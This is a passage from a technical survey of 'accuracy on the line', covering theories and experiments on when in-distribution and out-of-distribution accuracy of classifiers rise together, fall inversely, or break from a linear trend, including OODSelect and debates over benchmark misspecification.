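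The theorem's line has no intercept, so a model with 50 per cent ID accuracy should also get 50 per cent OOD. But the lines that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 have clearly negative intercepts. Those benchmarks have many classes, so 50 per cent is far above chance, and the theorem's two-class setting gives little guidance on what OOD accuracy to expect there.

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, used almost the same setting to study why agreement between models often follows the accuracy line. If a shift only rescales the class centres or the noise, the accuracies of all linear classifiers lie exactly on a line, even in few dimensions. But agreement between two classifiers follows the same line only if their similarity falls within a certain range. With isotropic noise in 500 dimensions,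 trained classifiers mostly fell within that range, but when a few directions carried most of the variation, their similarity varied widely. They also proved that, in this setting, agreement cannot lie close to the line when accuracy is far from it, which supports using agreement as a warning sign.

### Shifts that break the line

The theorem requires Δ to be independent of the classifier. If someone who knows θ chooses Δ to point in the opposite direction, the cosine between them is −1 in any number of dimensions. Miller and colleagues simulated a much weaker attack, with a Δ 3 per cent as long as the random one but aimed against one classifier. This broke the linear trend, and the targeted classifier departed from it most. The attack worked because a cosine of 0.03 is about ten times the typical random value in 100,000 dimensions. ImageNet-A is roughly a real-world counterpart, since its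 makers chose images that a single network misclassified.

Pretraining data can also carry information about the shift. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution, closer to the OOD data, to the training set, which raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. For each amount of extra data, the models lay roughly on a separate line. Similarly, camera-trap networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from those trained from scratch.

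A change in covariance can break the linear trend even when no one designed the shift to target a particular model. Suppose one classifier relies on a weak measurement with little noise, with class centres at ±0.2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Another relies on a strong but noisy measurement, with class centres at ±1 and a noise standard deviation of 1. The table gives their accuracy on the ID data, on data with noise of variance 1 added to both measurements, and on data with added noise that doubles the variance of each.

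| Classifier relies on | ID (%) | Equal noise added (%) | Matched noise added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, clean measurement | 97.7 | 57.9 | 92.1 |
| Strong, noisy measurement | 84.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

Equal noise swamps the faint measurement and reverses the order of the classifiers. Matched noise divides both probits by √2, so the two stay on one line. In general, if Σ is the covariance of the ID noise and someone adds isotropic noise of variance v, the squared ratio of a classifier's ID probit to its OOD probit is

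1 + v‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ).

This is the same for all classifiers only if Σ is itself isotropic. The formula also suggests that a penalty on large weights should help, because a classifier needs large weights to use faint measurements. In the simulation, the linear classifiers with the best OOD accuracy were those trained with a strong penalty on the squared weights.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so the distribution of pixel values is far from isotropic. The theory therefore predicts that ordinary Gaussian noise should disturb the linear trend on CIFAR-10, and that noise with the same covariance as the images should disturb it much less. The survey's noise test matched this prediction, with an R² of 0.44 for ordinary noise and 0.93 for covariance-matched noise. Because both tests used the same models and images, this is good evidence that covariance matters, but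 it does not explain why the trend remains nearly perfectly linear under fog.

### Curves for ridge-regularised models

*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) reaches a similar result from different assumptions. Its models are linear and trained with a ridge penalty on the squared weights. The covariance of the inputs changes while the labelling rule stays the same. As the number of dimensions and training examples grows, each model's weights come to resemble a scaled copy of the correct weights plus random noise. This leaves so few ways for models to differ that any two with the same ID error also have the same OOD error, whatever their training-set size, penalty strength or amount of label noise.

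If the OOD inputs vary only in directions that the training data covered, the error rates R satisfy

ln tan(π·R_OOD) = ln tan(π·R_ID) + ½ ln h,

where h is above 1 if the shift gives more importance to features that the models learned poorly. With an h of 4, ID accuracies of 80 and 95 per cent correspond to OOD accuracies of 69.2 and 90.2. LeJeune and colleagues note that this transform looks very much like the probit. But a harder shift lowers the whole line here, whereas in the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues it makes the line flatter.

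When OOD inputs vary in directions that were absent from training, improving ID performance cannot eliminate all OOD errors. If an eighth of the directions were absent, even a model with no ID errors would get about 11.5 per cent of the OOD examples wrong.

The result holds for the error rate, but not for logistic or hinge loss, which developers commonly minimise in training. A model with a lower ID loss can have a higher OOD loss, so LeJeune and colleagues advise choosing models by their error rate.

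The curve also depends on the features that a model uses. LeJeune and colleagues trained several networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset and tested them on ARDIS, a harder collection. With two parameters fitted to each network, the theory matched the results well for every network except a ResNet-50, but the networks followed different curves. It therefore remains puzzling that very different architectures share one line in the surveys.

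### Models that make similar errors

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, offer an explanation that does not assume Gaussian data or linear models. It starts from the observation that a stronger model correctly classifies most of the images that a weaker one does. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 per cent, and each correctly classifies every image that a weaker one does. All three get the easiest 60 per cent of the images right. The middle and strong models also get the next 10 per cent right, and only the strong model gets a further 10 per cent right.

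These groups of images change in size on new data. The middle model's lead over the weak one is the size of the second group, and the strong model's lead over the middle one is the size of the third. If the second and third groups grow or shrink by the same factor, the three models stay on a line. If the three groups instead become 50, 40 and 0 per cent of the new data, the accuracies are 50, 90 and 90 per cent, and the middle model is 20 points above the line through the other two.

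A mild shift alone is not enough either. Mania and Sra construct three models with the same ID accuracies but independent errors, and a shift no larger by their measure than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. After the shift, the models' accuracies are 64.6, 57.3 and 82.6 per cent, which puts the middle model 16.3 points below the line. If the stronger models had got everything right that the weaker ones did, the middle model would have been at most 5.5 points off the line.

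They checked both conditions on 66 of the ImageNet models from Recht and colleagues' replication. For each pair of models, they measured the share of images that the less accurate model got right and the more accurate one got wrong. This share was below 9 per cent for every pair and below 5 per cent for 76 per cent of pairs. If two models had accuracies of 70 and 80 per cent and made independent errors, the share would be 14 per cent.

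To measure the shift, they grouped the images, for every set of three models, by which of the three classified them correctly. They left out the images that all three got right or all three got wrong, because a change in the number of such images changes all three models' accuracies equally. This gave 274,560 groups. Each group's share of ImageNetV2 was between 0.69p − 0.005 and 1.38p + 0.008, where p is its share of ImageNet.

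With these limits and a 5 per cent allowance for images that only the weaker model gets right, models with 60, 70 and 80 per cent ID accuracy can all lie within 4.2 points of some line. Tighter limits, which hold for 95 per cent of the groups, reduce this to about 2.3 points. Every observed model is within one point of the probit line. Mania and Sra suspect that the probit's success is partly luck, because two straight line segments fitted to the raw accuracies do almost as well, with an R² of 0.997 against 0.998 for the probit fit.

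Mania and Sra's explanation accounts for the shared line more directly than the Gaussian model does, but it is harder to use for prediction. Checking the size of the shift requires labelled OOD data and several tested models, which are already enough to plot the accuracies directly. For CIFAR-10.1, some small groups grew so much that the same kind of limit gives only a weak guarantee. Mania and Sra also leave open why models make such similar errors, including whether the cause is training data or model design. A new model that classifies different images correctly than its predecessors did could fall off the line, even under a mild shift.

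### A two-feature example

A small example shows how the same shift can produce a rising or a falling trend. Suppose that a camera-trap classifier has to tell two species apart, with y = 1 for one and y = −1 for the other. It uses two measurements. The animal's shape, z1, has mean y and variance 1 at every site. The background, z2, has mean m·y and variance 1, where m is 1 at the old sites and −0.5 at the new ones. The background is therefore a spurious feature, which points weakly towards the wrong species at new sites. The classifier answers with the sign of

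z1 + w·z2,

where w is the weight it gives to the background. If its score also contains random noise of variance v, its accuracy is

Φ((1 + w·m) / √(1 + w² + v)).

| Background weight w | Noise variance v | ID (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 91.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 92.1 | 63.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 84.1 | 59.9 |

With no noise, raising w from 0 to 1 increases ID accuracy by 8 points and lowers OOD accuracy by about 20. If w stays at 1 and the noise variance falls from 2 to 0, ID accuracy again rises by 8 points, but OOD accuracy rises from 59.9 to 63.8 per cent. The slope therefore depends on both the shift and how the compared models differ.

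For any fixed w, models with different amounts of noise lie exactly on a probit line with slope (1 − 0.5w)/(1 + w). Models that all have w = 1 would therefore lie on a perfect line with slope 0.25, even though every one of them relies on the background. Measured against that line, the model with w = 0 would have an effective robustness of +24.2 points. A straight baseline is thus no evidence that the models used to fit it avoid spurious features.

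Training on ID data makes the model rely on the spurious feature here, because a w of 1 gives the highest possible ID accuracy. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove a more general version for linear regression, in which using one more spurious feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error if the feature's relation to the label changes enough. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark suited to detecting reliance on spurious features should not show a strong positive linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy.

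A classifier can rely on the background even when shape alone is enough to identify the object. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, tested this with handwritten digits and an added two-valued feature that stood for the background, as in a photo of an animal. The digits alone were enough to get every label right, but the more closely this feature matched the label in training, the lower the classifier's accuracy when the match was reversed in the test.

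### Assumptions that real data break

The Gaussian theory might apply to the final layer of an image network, which is usually a linear classifier on features computed by earlier layers, even though the whole network is not a linear function of pixels. But those features may have too few effective dimensions for the theory to work well. LeJeune and colleagues examined the 512 final features of YOLOv5, a network that finds objects in photographs, and found that 100 directions accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation. In 100 dimensions, the limit calculated earlier allows deviations of several points from the line. Many real trends are tighter than that, so high dimension alone probably doesn't explain them.

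The direction of a real shift is also not random. A new hospital changes the stain and a new camera site changes the background, and a classifier may have learned to use either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an exactly perpendicular shift as very unlikely. In its linear model, which is used to study mislabelled training data, small overlaps with many irrelevant features can add up to a large loss of accuracy. The Gaussian model also assumes that all examples of a class shift in the same way, but real OOD sets often mix unlike examples. According to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this mixing can itself produce a rising trend.

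Text consists of separate words rather than points in Gaussian clouds. A more serious difficulty for language models is that their pretraining text may resemble the OOD test, in which case the model is not independent of the shift. The distance between old and new data is also an incomplete guide to their performance. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learns a task from examples in its prompt. The transformer did no better than random guessing when the new features were perpendicular to all the training features, but it could fail just as badly when the new features spanned exactly the same space as the training features.

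## Cases where better in-distribution models do worse elsewhere

A model that relies more on a spurious feature can gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy, as the two-feature example showed. The surveys suggested that this seldom happens with real data. Wenzel and colleagues saw no such trade-off in their 172 pairs of datasets, and Mania and Sra attributed the linear trends partly to mild shifts. But in 2023, Teney and colleagues found that OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose on several existing benchmark datasets. They argued that the surveys had missed this because they compared models trained in similar ways.

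### Classifiers that rely on different features

Teney and colleagues ran their main experiment on Camelyon17, the tumour-tissue benchmark on which models with similar ID accuracy had earlier differed widely in OOD accuracy. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds, which determine the random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights. They froze every layer except the last, a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. For each network, they then retrained this last layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers in total.

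Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so these classifiers tend to settle on similar features. To get more variety, Teney and colleagues also trained linear classifiers in groups of 24 and penalised any two for relying on the same features. The quantity that training minimises is

L = L_classification + λ · Σ_x Σ_{i<j} ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h),

where h is the list of features for training image x, and g_i(h) is classifier i's score for its top answer. The gradient ∇g_i(h) records how much that score would change if each feature rose slightly. If two classifiers both rely only on the first of two features, their gradients might be (1, 0) and (1, 0), with a product of 1. If one of them switches to the other feature, its gradient becomes (0, 1) and the product falls to 0. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because this gave a wide range of ID accuracies. In total they trained 24,000 classifiers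 in this way.

### Falling trends on Camelyon17

Among the ordinary classifiers built on any one network, longer training usually raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The effect was small, and in enlarged plots for the OOD validation images, both accuracies vary by only about two points. The pattern is much clearer among the classifiers trained for diversity, whose ID accuracy ranges from about 70 to nearly 100 per cent. As their ID accuracy rises, OOD accuracy first rises, then peaks and falls. This is easy to see for some of the ten networks and hard for others.

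Teney and colleagues then plotted the same results as they would appear in a survey, keeping only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and putting all ten networks in one plot. The falling trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical band like those Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

In an invented example, network A scores 96 per cent ID and 82 per cent OOD early in training, and 97 and 80 per cent at the end. Network B goes from 96.5 and 89 per cent to 97.5 and 87 per cent. Each network gains one ID point and loses two OOD points. But someone who compares only the finished networks will find that B is better than A on both tests, and may conclude that ID gains carry over to OOD accuracy.

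Testing many architectures doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because different architectures can rely on similar features when trained in the same way. Models can also differ a great deal even if they share an architecture and training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed. The copies had similar ID accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but varied widely on HANS, an OOD test of the same skill.

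The diverse classifiers are a selected group too, since few developers would train a model to disagree with 23 others. They show that the same network features can support a classifier with lower ID and higher OOD accuracy, but not that a developer who trains in the usual way would face a large trade-off. For the ordinary classifiers, the choice of network mattered far more than the length of training. The plots for one network cover OOD accuracies from 45 to 70 per cent, and those for another cover 65 to 90. ID and OOD accuracy can therefore rise together among the models people usually train, even if some less usual model does better OOD.

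The trade-off is not inherent to the task either. Teney and colleagues note that the best published methods for Camelyon17, which use additional knowledge about the task, achieve higher ID and OOD accuracy than any model in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues looked for the same pattern on five other datasets, this time without the diversity penalty. They used ordinary training and several well-known alternatives, such as training on equal numbers of examples from each class. They ran each experiment with ten seeds and recorded in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy after every pass through the data. By their count, the two were inversely correlated on four of the five datasets.

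| Data | Task | OOD score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific preprints | Choose one of 172 subjects | Accuracy in another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell two kinds of bird apart | Worst group of bird and background | Falling trend |
| CivilComments | Recognise toxic comments | Worst group of label and topic | Trade-off with full fine-tuning, almost none when only the last layer is trained |
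| Yearbook portraits | Classify as male or female | Accuracy in another period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the top |
| Hospital records | Predict readmission | Score in another period | Mostly rising |

These results are not equally strong evidence about natural shifts. Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset in which the usual background of each bird is reversed between training and test. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD score is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, so a falling trend may mean that a model improved on most examples while getting worse on a minority. The preprint abstracts are the clearest natural case in the table. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are.

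They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. With a mild shift, such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2, ID and OOD accuracy rise together. As the shift grows, more of the useful training features become misleading, so the trend first breaks down and then turns negative. With an extreme shift, every model does badly. They call this ordering informal. Size alone can't be enough to predict the pattern, because a small change in a feature that every model uses might do more harm than a large change in one that no model uses.

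The relation between models' accuracy on two distributions can also be nonlinear. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), Liang, Mao and colleagues compared models' accuracy on different subpopulations of the same data and found a negative correlation among some models and a positive one among others. A single straight-line baseline would give misleading values of effective robustness on both sides of the point where the correlation changes sign.

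### Choosing a model by its ID score

Miller and colleagues suggested that a strong correlation between ID and OOD performance could simplify development, because developers could focus on a single metric. Wenzel and colleagues also relied on the rising trends when they advised people who want better OOD accuracy to concentrate on reducing ID error. They thought there was little risk that large pretrained models would overfit to the fine-tuning task.

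This advice works until OOD accuracy reaches its peak. After that, a developer who always keeps the version with the best ID score will discard models with higher OOD accuracy. Among the ordinary Camelyon17 classifiers, this would typically lower OOD accuracy by no more than a point or two, but in the two-feature example it would lower it by about 20 points.

Selecting models by ID score can also hide the evidence that this is a bad rule. Teney and colleagues criticise a comparison of image networks by Angarano and colleagues, who kept only the versions with the best ID scores and trained all the networks for the same large number of passes through the training data. That comparison could not have found a method that gives up some ID accuracy for a better OOD score. Lynch and colleagues reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on a new benchmark, but all their methods had 98 to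 99 per cent ID accuracy. ID accuracy hardly varied, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

Developers often have no labelled data from the setting where they will use a model, so an ID score may be the only one available. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures, such as accuracy on more than one distribution. This fits Wenzel and colleagues' finding that accuracy on other OOD datasets was the most reliable guide. The two groups disagree mainly about what to do when only an ID score is available.

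A falling baseline also changes the meaning of effective robustness. Suppose the baseline passes through Network A's two results, 96 per cent ID with 82 per cent OOD early in training and 97 per cent ID with 80 per cent OOD later. A new model that scores 97 per cent ID and 81 per cent OOD has an effective robustness of +1 point, but its relative robustness compared with the early version of Network A is −1 point. A researcher who reported only the effective robustness would miss that stopping Network A's training sooner gave better OOD accuracy.

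### Memorised label errors

Sanyal and colleagues identified one way ordinary training can make out-of-distribution accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. Their training data contained both wrong labels and a spurious feature, and the networks memorized the wrong labels.

Sanyal and colleagues first used Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the task is to say whether a digit is below five. The colour is also a clue. It matched the label for 35 per cent of the examples in one part of the training data, 70 per cent in another and only 10 per cent in the OOD test. The researchers flipped some of the training labels at random and trained networks of different widths until the networks made no errors on the training set. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when there was little label noise, but the correlation became negative with more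 noise.

For a more realistic test, they used satellite images from five regions. They selected the training images so that 90 per cent followed a fixed pairing of region and label, which made the region a spurious feature. They also added label noise with a probability of 0.5, and the OOD images came from a later period. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks with different architectures, widths and training settings.

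When the labels were clean, ID and OOD accuracy rose together despite the spurious link between region and label. When the labels were noisy and the networks memorised all of them, the correlation became negative. With noisy labels but no link between region and label, the correlation was almost zero, so in this experiment it took both the noise and the spurious link to reverse the trend.

Networks that did not fully memorise the noisy labels still showed a positive correlation, though a weaker one than networks trained on clean labels. Some had stopped training early, while others were narrower or had stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages complex solutions). Early stopping can help preserve the correlation, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the other settings. A noise probability of 0.5 is also extreme, so the size of the effect may not carry over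 to carefully labelled data.

A network cannot fit a wrong label using the features that identify the object, so it probably learns to use other features of the image. This does little harm as long as those features behave as they did in training. If they change, the network can misclassify images it would otherwise get right.

### Conditions for the theorem

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. They divide the features into signal features, which are enough to classify every example correctly, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the true label. The shift changes only the nuisance features. The theorem then needs three conditions on the trained classifier:

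- The nuisance features it uses have weights that are neither close to zero nor extremely large.
- On average, the shift pushes those features in the direction that lowers the classifier's score for the correct class.
- The classifier's scores for correctly classified examples are small enough for the combined push to overturn them.

Let k be the number of nuisance features in use, w_min and w_max the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, and g the average push per unit of weight. Let C be the largest score that the shift has to overturn, and σ a measure of how much the shift varies from example to example. For a correctly classified example in the affected class, the probability that the shift makes the answer wrong is at least

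1 − exp(−k · (w_min · g − C/k)² / (2σ² · w_max²)).

Suppose that every weight is 1, g is 0.25, σ is 1 and C is 10. The probability that the shift overturns the answer is at least 67.5 per cent with 100 nuisance features and at least 99.9 per cent with 300. The small changes add up because they all push the same way, while the features' random variations partly cancel.

Label noise isn't part of the theorem, but a separate result shows that memorising noisy labels can produce large nuisance weights in one simple type of linear model. Sanyal and colleagues also ran simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, and flipped 20 per cent of the training labels. A larger training set raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because it contained more wrong labels and the classifier used more nuisance features to fit them. With clean labels, more data improved both.

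The theorem's condition on the direction of the shift is demanding. In their simulations, Sanyal and colleagues calculated the shift from each classifier's own weights, so that it always worked against that classifier. The correlation was negative when the angle between the shift and the most harmful direction was below 45 degrees, and became more positive as the angle approached 90. A random direction in 300 dimensions would typically be within a few degrees of 90. The theorem therefore explains why memorised noise makes a model vulnerable, but not how often real shifts will expose this weakness. The satellite images are better evidence of how often that happens, because nobody aimed their shift at a particular network.

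### How OODSelect works

A rising trend over a whole OOD test set can also hide a falling trend on part of it. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 70, 80 and 90 per cent and take an OOD test of ten images. On six of the images they get 2, 4 and 6 right. On the other four they get 3, 2 and 1 right. Their total scores are 5, 6 and 7 out of ten, so the model with the highest ID accuracy also has the highest OOD score, even though it does worst on the second group of images.

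Teney and colleagues mention a real example, CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of images on which Kaplun and colleagues found that accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. Salaudeen and colleagues developed an algorithm called OODSelect to look for such subsets in any OOD test. It has four steps:

1. Train a large and varied collection of models on the ID training data.
2. Measure each model's ID accuracy, and record which OOD examples it gets right.
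3. Fix a number S, and look for the S examples on which ID and OOD accuracy have the lowest possible correlation across the models.
4. Recalculate the correlation on those examples with models that played no part in the selection.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all in step 3. Salaudeen and colleagues instead give each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights gradually to minimise

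corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(s)) + λ · (S − Σ_j s_j)².

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to S. The method may miss the best subset, and there may be no subset with a negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60 per cent of the models to select the subset, 20 per cent to choose the method's settings and the remaining 20 per cent for the final result.

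### Results on seven OOD tests

For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models, from AlexNet to recent transformers. They treated a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak and looked for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The table gives the results on held-out models.

| OOD data | Examples | Correlation, all | Largest subset | Share | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
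|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from LabelMe | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps, one new site | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
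| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray models were trained on four collections to detect whether an image showed any abnormal finding, and the OOD images came from a fifth. In their main plot, Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 on all the OOD images and −0.60 on a selected 55,000, though their full table of results, used above, gives −0.46 for a subset of that size. The negative correlation is much stronger on smaller subsets. With 10,000 selected X-rays, the ordinary and rank correlations are both −0.99.

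Rank correlation is less sensitive to a few unusual models. For hospital 5 and the sketches, it is positive on the selected subset, so most pairs of models there keep the same order as on the ID test. The negative ordinary correlation probably comes from a minority of models far from the rest. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not change their findings, which is convincing for the X-rays and CivilComments but not for hospital 5 or the sketches.

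OODSelect can enlarge a subset with images that make no difference to the comparison between models. Suppose that accuracy on 1,000 images falls steadily as ID accuracy rises, and someone adds 2,000 images that every model gets right. On the plain percentage scale, the correlation stays exactly the same, because each model's new score is the same linear function of its old one, but the slope becomes flatter. The size of the 55,000-X-ray subset therefore does not show that better ID models do worse on each X-ray, or that they lose much accuracy on the subset as a whole.

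### Whether the search guarantees the result

Anyone who searches thousands of images for those that good models get wrong will find some, but if the pattern were only luck, it should not recur in other models. On the X-rays and CivilComments, the held-out models also show strong negative correlations. Because the random split of models can still put close relatives, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, on both sides, Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the test with entirely different families of architecture for selection and evaluation. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions stayed the same. The example they show is the X-ray task, which also has the strongest effect in the main experiment.

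They also drew random subsets of the same sizes. A random subset of 55,000 X-rays gave a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as the full set, so the reversal does not come from using fewer images. This control does not test the effect of searching, because the random subsets were drawn without a search.

The most informative comparison is with choosing the images that the most models got wrong. If OODSelect only found difficult images, this simpler rule should work about as well.

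| OOD data | Subset size | OODSelect | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 10,000 | −0.99 | −0.37 |
| Chest X-rays | 40,000 | −0.97 | 0.64 |
| Camera traps | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.22 |
| VLCS | 800 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 5,000 | −0.43 | −0.44 |

Difficulty cannot explain the X-ray result. For VLCS, the difference between the two methods is smaller than the standard error of either correlation, and for 5,000 images from hospital 5 there is no difference. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the correlation on the most misclassified images as near zero, which is true of many small subsets but not of all sizes. For many of the smallest subsets it is exactly zero, presumably because every model gets every image wrong, leaving no variation to correlate.

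Wrong labels in the OOD test are another possible cause. On a mislabelled image, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and so be marked wrong. Held-out models would show the same pattern, so testing them can't rule this out. But there is some evidence against this explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested zero-shot models trained on images and text. On the selected images, these models' accuracy rose with their ID accuracy, with correlations of 0.94 for the X-rays and 0.62 to 1.00 for the other image datasets. If most of the selected images had wrong labels, the better zero-shot models should have done worse too.

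Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating the zero-shot results as proof of robustness. The zero-shot models were not deliberately trained on the sources of either the ID or the OOD images, so both may be equally unfamiliar to them. Or the models may have seen both during pretraining, since many of the datasets are public.

### What the selected images have in common

If a spurious feature causes the reversal, the selected images should differ from the rest in some recognisable way. Salaudeen and colleagues checked this using the patient records in the X-ray data. A residual category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, had a prevalence of 68 per cent in the selected subset and 61 per cent in the full set. The share of X-rays with no finding was almost unchanged, at 39 and 38 per cent. The subset also differed significantly in patients' sex and race and in the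 presence of support devices. These differences are clues to what the models rely on, but none identifies a cause.

Salaudeen and colleagues show example images from the new camera-trap site. Those in the selected subset include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those excluded include centred bobcats in daylight. They also asked language models to describe the differences for several datasets, but the descriptions were inconsistent. When they instead picked the OOD images least similar to the ID images, as measured by a pretrained network, the correlations were often positive, so looking unfamiliar is not enough to place an image in a subset.

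Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than randomly chosen ones would, which Salaudeen and colleagues take as a sign of coherence. But every subset came from the same algorithm and the same record of right and wrong answers, so the overlap mainly shows that the algorithm is consistent, not that the images share a meaningful feature.

Salaudeen and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of combining unlike examples, and in another version that it "is often" one. "Can be" fits the evidence better, because the effect is large on some datasets and barely present on the sketches.

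### Whether benchmarks with a line are misspecified

Olawale Salaudeen and a different group of coauthors go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Developers of domain-generalisation methods want models that ignore spurious features, but on benchmarks such as those in DomainBed, ordinary training often does best and ID gains carry over to OOD performance. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the shifts in such benchmarks do not make the spurious features harmful. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every predictive feature in the training data and still do best OOD, because ignoring some of those features then can't improve its score.

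In Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Sanmi Koyejo gives the example of a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays. Many of the patients with this condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube may do well at any hospital where most of the affected patients have one, but it could still miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A benchmark would expose this fault only if the tube were a poor indicator of the condition in the benchmark's OOD images.

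*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, states the condition for a well-specified benchmark. The link between the non-causal features and the label must either reverse in the OOD data or become weak enough relative to the noise. The two-feature camera-trap example shows what "weak enough" means. Let m be the strength of the background as a clue at the new sites, where 1 is its strength at the old ones. The table compares the OOD accuracy of a model that uses only the animal's shape with that of a model that gives equal weight to shape and background.

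| m at new sites | Shape only (%) | Shape and background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.6 | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| 0.2 | 84.1 | 80.2 |
| −0.5 | 84.1 | 63.8 |

The two models score equally when m is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. On a benchmark with an m of 0.6, the background has shifted, but the model that relies on it still scores higher. The model that ignores the background scores higher only if the shift removes more than about 59 per cent of the clue's strength, though the shift does not need to reverse the clue.

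Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They find that most leading OOD datasets still show accuracy on the line. They list the few datasets that meet their conditions and suggest building new benchmarks around natural interventions such as a pandemic, which could change which patients receive a chest X-ray and so make previously useful clues less reliable.

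A line does not prove that a benchmark is misspecified, because the line also depends on which models researchers compare. In the two-feature example, models that all rely equally on a harmful background can still lie on a perfect rising line. Testing a model that ignored the background on the same benchmark would reveal the problem. Camelyon17 may be a real case of this. The OODSelect models had a correlation of 0.99 on hospital 4 and 0.80 on hospital 5, whereas Teney and colleagues found falling trends when they varied the features used by classifiers built on a single network. Before rejecting a benchmark because it shows a line, researchers should test models that differ in how much they rely on the suspected feature.

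A benchmark can show no linear trend between in-distribution and OOD scores and still be unsuitable for testing reliance on spurious features. OOD scores can scatter because a test has too little independent information, which Miller and colleagues considered a possible cause on Camelyon17. Random scores would also show no trend, but they would be useless for this purpose.

A broader reply to the argument is that a benchmark that shows the line may still represent the shifts people meet in practice. If a new group of camera traps is typical of the sites where ecologists will use a classifier, and better ID models do better there, then ID accuracy is a good basis for choosing one. A model that uses the background may even be the right choice, as long as the background remains a helpful clue. The OODSelect paper acknowledges a similar view, which it associates with Wenzel and colleagues, that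 a correlation is not spurious if it still holds in aggregate OOD data.

Stanford HAI says that benchmarks where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy fall on a line represent an ideal setting, in which ordinary training works well by default. It objects to using them as evidence of safety in settings that are not ideal, such as medical diagnosis. A clue can help a model on average and still harm a particular group. OODSelect gives the example of a link between occupation and gender that persists in both training and test data. A model that relies on this link may score well overall while making worse decisions about people who don't fit the pattern.

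The right benchmark therefore depends on the decision. An ecologist who wants to estimate a classifier's average accuracy at new sites needs a representative sample of those sites, whether or not the results form a line. A hospital that wants to find out whether an X-ray model depends on chest tubes needs images of collapsed lungs without tubes and of healthy lungs with them, even if such patients are rare.

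## Training data and the robustness of CLIP

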